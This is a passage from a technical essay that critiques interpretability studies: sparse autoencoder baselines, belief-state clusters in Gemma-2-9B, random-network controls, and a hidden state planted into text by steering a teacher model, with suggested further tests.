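Two interventions test whether the clusters matter for the output. X first replaced the activation at one position with another from either the same cluster or a different one. In the easy version, a replacement from a different cluster changed the prediction by 0.227 nats more than one from the same cluster. X then inserted the average activation of a cluster and compared the output with the emission probabilities of the matching state. In the easy version, this brought the output 0.46 nats closer to those probabilities, while the average of a wrong cluster moved it further away. In the hard version, right and wrong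 clusters worked about equally well.

These tests may be less demanding than they look. The label that X gives the activations normally denotes the output of the second block, which is the last in this network. If so, a swapped activation goes straight to the output layer and produces the same prediction it produced at its original position. The swap then shows that positions in one cluster have similar predictions, but it can't show that later blocks use the cluster, because there are none.

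### The sparse autoencoder

X trained one sparse autoencoder design on the same activations and repeated the transition analysis with it. The divergences were 0.117, 0.258 and 0.416 for the easy, medium and hard versions, compared with 0.114, 0.221 and 0.360 for the raw activations. The autoencoder did almost as well as the raw activations on the easy version and worse on the other two.

This is weak evidence about dictionaries in general. The autoencoder has 128 latents, of which at most 16 can be active at once. It was trained for two passes over the 480 fitting sequences, which contain 19,200 activation vectors. Even with batches as small as 64, that is only 600 updates, whereas Menon and colleagues trained their dictionaries for 5,000 and Hindupur and colleagues for 10,000. X fixed the settings in advance, which protects against picking a lucky result, but it tested only one configuration,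 so we can't tell how a better one would perform.

The measure also suits a dictionary poorly, because it tests whether four clusters reproduce the transitions, not whether any latent tracks a state or its probability. If the dictionary tiled the belief, as the Mess3 calculation suggests it might, K-means would have to sort the tiles into four groups and might divide them badly. A more direct test would find the latent that best predicts each state's probability and compare its score with that of the best latent from a dictionary trained on the untrained network's activations. X did not train such a dictionary.

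### Two conditions for evidence of learning

Recovering a generating variable is evidence that the network *learned* it only if the recovery beats both the same analysis of an untrained copy and a prediction from the last few tokens. For a dictionary, the same analysis must include the search for the best latent. If a researcher picks the best of 1,024 latents on the trained network, the control is the best of 1,024 latents from a dictionary trained on the untrained network, with both scored on fresh strings.

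The two baselines help catch different mistakes. Part of speech in Menon's English grammar depends only on the current word, so a history of one token predicts it perfectly and no latent can do better. By contrast, the last four tokens give little information about whether bracket depth is 3 or 11, because they can change it by at most four. But a probe could probably recover some of the depth information from an untrained transformer, as with the arithmetic counter, so the untrained network is the harder baseline to beat for bracket depth.

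*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found the same surprising result in a network that designs molecules. Probes recovered every property almost as well from an untrained copy as from the trained network. For drug-likeness, the main property of interest, the scores were 0.586 with training and 0.581 without.

Balcells and colleagues built a history baseline into the input by giving language models some sequences from the full hidden process and others that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens or of neighbouring pairs. They tested how well the activations predicted the belief that the full process would assign to the last *k* tokens. The simplified sequences gave surprisingly high R² values for three of the four families of processes. For most parameter settings, sequences from the full process still gave higher values once *k* was large enough, and only this difference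 suggests that the models track more than neighbouring tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) found a similarly small margin, with an R² of 0.49 for the main network and 0.41 for a control that had never been exposed to the order of the hidden variable's states.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes randomising a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint as alternatives to a fully random network. A checkpoint would suit X's experiment because it would show whether a variable appears as the predictions improve. If the trained network scores no better than an untrained one, it may still use information that random weights would also have passed on. Only an intervention can show whether it does.

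### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent, and they measured how well the explanation predicted where the latent was active. In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores. The scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so a consistent vector per token seems to be enough for a good score.

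The latents themselves did differ, responding to a wider variety of tokens in later layers of the trained networks but staying tied to one or a few in the random networks. The token-history baseline is meant to detect this kind of difference. The gap in explanation scores was also wider for the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which dictionaries found much more structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Small networks trained on formal languages may therefore pass this test more easily than large language models do.

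*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and randomised parts of the dictionary. The best of these partly random dictionaries came close to ordinary ones on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts from single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits of the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

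Most of these close results come from comparisons with a baseline that is only partly random. Each decoder direction starts at random and can move as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays above 0.8. This leaves ample room to learn, because a direction at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature of the network, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With a fully frozen decoder, the share of variance that the dictionary explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. But on single-latent detection, even the frozen decoder matched the trained dictionary at one sparsity setting. With tens of thousands of latents, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

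Trained dictionaries do better in other studies. Chanin compared one with a random encoder that had equally many active latents, and the random encoder scored far lower on all six benchmarks. Even so, it reached 0.744 on concept detection, which someone without the baseline could mistake for a weak but real result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a trained dictionary beat a random one of the same width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons, on tasks that include formal mathematics and matching terms across languages. The number of wins that would count as success was fixed in advance.

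Using a formal language makes both comparisons quick. Menon's networks and dictionaries are small, so a researcher could train one more dictionary on an untrained copy of the network and another with a frozen decoder. If the best latent for "depth of 11 or more" still reached a correlation of 0.92 in either dictionary, the original correlation would reflect the search for the best latent more than what the network had learned.

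## From testbeds to natural text: Gemma-2-9B and a planted hidden state

After the trial on five artificial processes, Levinson applied the clustering pipeline to a language model, where there are no known answers to check the clusters against. Jerpelea planted a hidden variable in otherwise natural-looking text, so the answers were still known.

### Thirteen clusters in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson used a published dictionary that Google DeepMind trained on layer 20 of its model Gemma-2-9B. It has 16,384 latents, of which about 68 are active at a typical token. Levinson ran the pipeline on it and kept 13 clusters whose fitted simplexes seemed to have three or more corners. Three random clusters served as controls.

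To interpret the corners, Levinson had a language model describe the text near each one. For the cluster labelled 768_596, it described the three corners as third-person, first-person and second-person writing. A language model could well represent which of these it is reading. But at each corner a single latent accounts for at least 97 per cent of the cluster's activity, and the published descriptions of those three latents mention programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases. The two sets of labels have little in common, so at least one of them is unreliable.

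### The barycentric test

Tiling latents can also trace out a triangle, so Levinson tests each cluster by its barycentric coordinates, which are the weights of the corners in the fitted simplex.

The test compares two regressions that predict the probability Gemma assigns to a next token. One uses the coordinates and the other uses the best single latent in the cluster. The coordinates should predict better if the cluster encodes a mixture, but the best latent should do just as well if the latents merely tile a region. Levinson made this comparison for 50 tokens, once on samples near a corner and once on samples in the interior.

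Five of the 13 clusters passed on at least one set of samples:

| Cluster | Latents | Tokens won near a corner | R² near a corner, coordinates vs best latent | Tokens won in the interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 0.612 vs 0.539 | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 0.378 vs 0.244 | passes |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 0.269 vs 0.217 | 16% |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | coordinates worse | 100% |
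| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | coordinates worse | 84% |

The other eight clusters and all three random clusters failed on both sets. Levinson treats the contrast between five successes and none among the random clusters as the central result.

However, the coordinates can predict better than any single latent even if the network never holds a mixed belief. Suppose a network distinguishes three equally common kinds of text without uncertainty and has one latent for each. A particular word has probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the kind. The coordinates identify the kind, so they predict the word's probability with an R² of 1. The best single latent can only separate one kind from the other two, which gives an R² of 0.75.

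The interior samples partly guard against this, because purely discrete categories would leave the interior empty. Cluster 768_596 fails in the interior, where its coordinates have an R² of −0.003, slightly worse than always predicting the average, while the best latent reaches 0.093. This cluster has one latent per corner and an advantage only near the corners, so it looks more like three separate latents than a belief. Clusters 512_181 and 512_229 are better candidates. Since a triangle has two free coordinates, a fairer comparison would use the best pair of latents.

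A perfect dictionary can also fail the test. In Mess3, the probability of token A depends only on the probability of state A. A latent that tracked the probability of state A exactly would predict token A as well as all three coordinates together. If Levinson's procedure picks the best latent separately for each token, a dictionary with such a latent for each state would fail.

The transformer trained on five processes would be a good place to measure both kinds of error, but Levinson doesn't report running the barycentric test there. Each of the 432 tokens combines five symbols, so a single process's belief can explain only part of a token's probability. Adding up the probabilities of all tokens that have the same symbol for that process would solve this problem.

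### How much three random clusters can show

If five of the 16 clusters passed for reasons unrelated to whether they were random, all three random clusters would still fail 29 per cent of the time. Their failure is therefore weak evidence by itself.

The *p*-values look much stronger, at below 10⁻¹⁴ for each cluster that passed near the corners, but they treat the 50 tokens as independent. The tokens are not independent, because all 50 regressions use the same samples and coordinates. If the coordinates happen to separate code from prose better than any one latent does, they will do better on many tokens at once. If they do better on all 50, a test that assumes independence gives a value of about 10⁻¹⁵ even if every margin is tiny.

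The random clusters are also larger, with 17, 47 and 51 latents, compared with 4 to 26 for the real ones. The best of 51 latents is a stronger baseline than the best of six. Several dozen random clusters of matching sizes would give a much better estimate of how often a cluster passes the test by chance.

Two random clusters score higher than 12 of the 13 real ones on another of Levinson's measures, the difference in Gemma's predictions between samples near different corners divided by the difference between samples near the same corner. A ratio of 1 means that the corners make no difference, and the two random clusters score 1.33 and 1.31. Cluster 512_181, which has the most consistent advantage in the barycentric test, scores only 1.04. The only real cluster that scores higher than the two random ones, 768_140 at 1.99, fails the barycentric test.

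### Steering towards a corner

Levinson also tested whether the clusters affect what Gemma writes. The intervention takes a direction that points to one corner and adds it to the residual stream at a single position, for a limited number of new tokens, or for the whole continuation. An evaluator then judges whether the text has become more typical of that corner. Levinson reports the best score over the combinations tried.

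Levinson gives steering scores for eight real clusters and all three random ones. The random clusters score 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358. Six real clusters fall within that range, one falls below it at 0.118, and one, 768_596, is above it at 0.419. The averages are almost the same, at 0.28 for real clusters and 0.26 for random ones. Because eight of the eleven clusters are real, a real one would score highest 73 per cent of the time by chance. Levinson acknowledges that the overlap between real and random scores limits what they can show.

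Five clusters passed the barycentric test, but only 768_596 also has a steering score, so Levinson presents it as the case where prediction and intervention agree. Levinson left out 512_181 because the evaluator's accuracy in recognising text typical of at least one of its corners was below 0.15. The same rule would exclude 768_596, since the accuracy for its third corner is 0.069. That corner also accounts for 78 per cent of the cluster's near-corner samples, and Levinson suggests that it is a default state with no clear meaning. Steering works better towards the other two corners, with accuracies of 0.667 and 0.429.

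### Did the pipeline group the right latents?

These results also depend on whether latents that belong together ended up in the same cluster. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compares five measures of whether two latents encode the same variable. The researchers tested them on nine latents from dictionaries trained on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, three each for colours, days of the week and temperature. Two measures based on which latents are active together separated the three groups clearly. Similarity between decoder directions did not, because latents that cover different parts of a curved shape can point in quite different directions.

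Levinson's search for shared subspaces is less exposed to this problem, because it can still group two perpendicular latents that lie in the same plane. But the Llama dictionaries spread each shape over many more latents than the shape has dimensions, and some followed only one aspect of the shape, so a cluster could easily miss them. For example, most dictionaries had latents for the last digit of the year, which were active once every ten years.

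The same paper suggests a way to check the Gemma clusters. Dictionaries trained on the same layer had different individual latents, but they gave largely the same position for each example along a known shape. If 512_181 reflects a real variable, a second dictionary for layer 20 should contain a group of latents that gives nearly the same coordinates.

### Planting a hidden state in text

Balcells and colleagues fed pretrained models artificial strings, for which the correct answers are known. In two of their four families of processes, the activations predicted the belief better than a regression on the true next-token probabilities did. The networks therefore held information about the hidden state beyond what the next-token prediction reveals, but it is not yet known whether this information affects later tokens.

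Jerpelea instead changed the text, by steering a language model as it wrote so that its output contained traces of the steering. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt fine-tuned a student model on innocuous-looking data from a steered teacher. The student picked up the teacher's bias. It also picked up the steering vector itself, at the layers where they had steered the teacher.

Jerpelea's teacher is Gemma-2-2B, and the steering directions come from a published sparse autoencoder for its layer 12. The corpus came about as follows:

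1. Choose eight latents with nearly perpendicular decoder directions that are rarely active together in ordinary text. Arrange them in a ring.
2. Before each document, draw a path around the ring. At every token the state stays the same with probability 0.95 or moves to one of its two neighbours, with probability 0.025 for each. An average stay lasts 20 tokens.
3. Let the teacher write the document while adding the current state's direction to its residual stream. Jerpelea had to steer from layer 12 almost to the end of the network, because later layers undid a change made at one layer only.
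4. Before each new token, process the earlier text again without steering. The next token then depends only on the visible text and the current state.

The last step lets anyone who has the teacher compute the ideal belief exactly, with the same update as for any hidden Markov model. The only difference is that the emission probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so the ideal observer needs the teacher's predictions under all eight directions at every token.

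The finished corpus has 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. Jerpelea trained a student transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on this corpus. The student is a different network from the teacher and has narrower activation vectors. Unlike the students in *Subliminal Steering*, it therefore can't copy the teacher's steering vector and has to form its own representation of the eight states.

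### Does the student track the state?

Each token provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state, so a typical stay of 20 tokens provides one or two nats. Identifying one of eight equally likely states with certainty requires 2.08 nats. Even the ideal observer picks the correct state only 76.2 per cent of the time.

Jerpelea fitted a linear probe from the student's activations to the ideal belief on 4,000 documents and tested it on 1,000 others. The best layer reached an R² of 0.49. The state with the highest predicted probability was correct 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

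One of two control networks was trained on text that the teacher wrote without steering. A probe on this network recovered little of the belief but identified the state more often than chance, presumably because the eight directions also matter in ordinary text. This network is a more demanding control than an untrained one because it has learned the language but not the planted variable.

The other control learned from text with the same eight directions and the same average stay in each state, but the hidden state could jump to any of the other seven. It reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52 per cent on the ring documents. Most of the student's R² therefore requires only recognising each direction's effect on the text, and knowledge of the ring might account for the remaining 0.08.

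Jerpelea supports this reading by repeating the test on the part of each document before the first change of state, where knowing the possible moves should hardly help. There the two networks scored the same. But the difference in the original test comes from one network of each kind, and other training runs might change it. To estimate how large a difference to expect, one could compute the belief of an observer who wrongly assumes uniform jumps and measure how well it predicts the true belief.

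### Do the eight states form a ring?

To see how the network arranges the eight states, Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each one. In layers 9 to 11, a plot of these averages along their two main directions of variation showed them in the order of the ring.

Jerpelea recognised that this could be an artefact. Just after a change from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still contain traces of state 2. Since the previous state is always a neighbour, any such traces would pull neighbouring averages together. Jerpelea recomputed the averages using only tokens before the first change of state, and the ring disappeared from the plot.

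A more sensitive test looks for any plane in which the eight averages follow a circle:

$$\mu_i \approx u \cos\frac{2\pi i}{8} + v \sin\frac{2\pi i}{8}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average for state $i$, measured from the centre of all eight, and $u$ and $v$ are the directions to fit. At layer 11 this pattern explained 38 per cent of the variance between the averages. Eight states can be ordered around a ring in 2,520 ways, and the true order explained more of the variance than any other. For both control networks, the true order ranked near the middle.

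The ranking is good evidence that the ring in the data affected the network, but the effect is modest. Averaged over all 2,520 orders, the pattern explains two-sevenths of the variance (about 29 per cent), regardless of how the points are arranged. The true order explains about nine percentage points more than that average.

Jerpelea takes the ring as evidence of how the network arranges the states, which is separate from the shape of its beliefs, but the beliefs alone could produce a ring. Even before the first change of state, an ideal observer can't be sure that no change has happened, and if one has, the new state must be a neighbour. Suppose that in state 2 the average belief is 0.60 for state 2, 0.09 for each neighbour and 0.044 for each of the other five states. If the network stored all eight states at equal distances from each other and blended them according to its belief, the true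 order would explain 37 per cent of the variance, almost exactly what Jerpelea found. The control with uniform jumps wouldn't show this pattern, because the remaining belief would be spread evenly over the other states.

Using only tokens where the ideal observer is nearly certain of the state would help separate the two explanations. If the ring remained, that would mean the network had arranged the states themselves in a ring.

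### A dictionary for the student

Jerpelea used the teacher's sparse autoencoder only to plant the variable. The evidence from the student comes from linear probes and averages. Jerpelea trained no dictionary on the student and ran no interventions on it, so the study doesn't show whether a dictionary would have found the planted state, or whether the student uses the directions that the probe found.

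A dictionary trained on the student's activations could recover the state with one latent for each of its eight values, or split it into latents for pairs of neighbouring values or for different degrees of certainty. It could also miss the state, because the planted state affects the text only slightly, and reconstructing a small part of the activations does little to lower the dictionary's loss. In the bracket and arithmetic languages, by contrast, the known variables describe most of the structure in the strings.

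The natural control is a dictionary for the network trained on unsteered text. That dictionary may already have latents for the eight directions, because the directions came from ordinary features of the teacher. Interventions on the student can be checked against the teacher. Switching the student from state 2 to state 6 should change its next-token probabilities roughly as switching the steering direction changes the teacher's.

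Levinson says the main obstacle to confirming the Gemma clusters is the lack of text with verifiable positions in the simplex. Jerpelea's corpus provides such positions at every token, for a simplex with eight corners. Running Levinson's pipeline on the student would show how many of the clusters that pass the barycentric test follow the planted state. It would also show whether a cluster can follow the planted state and still fail the test.
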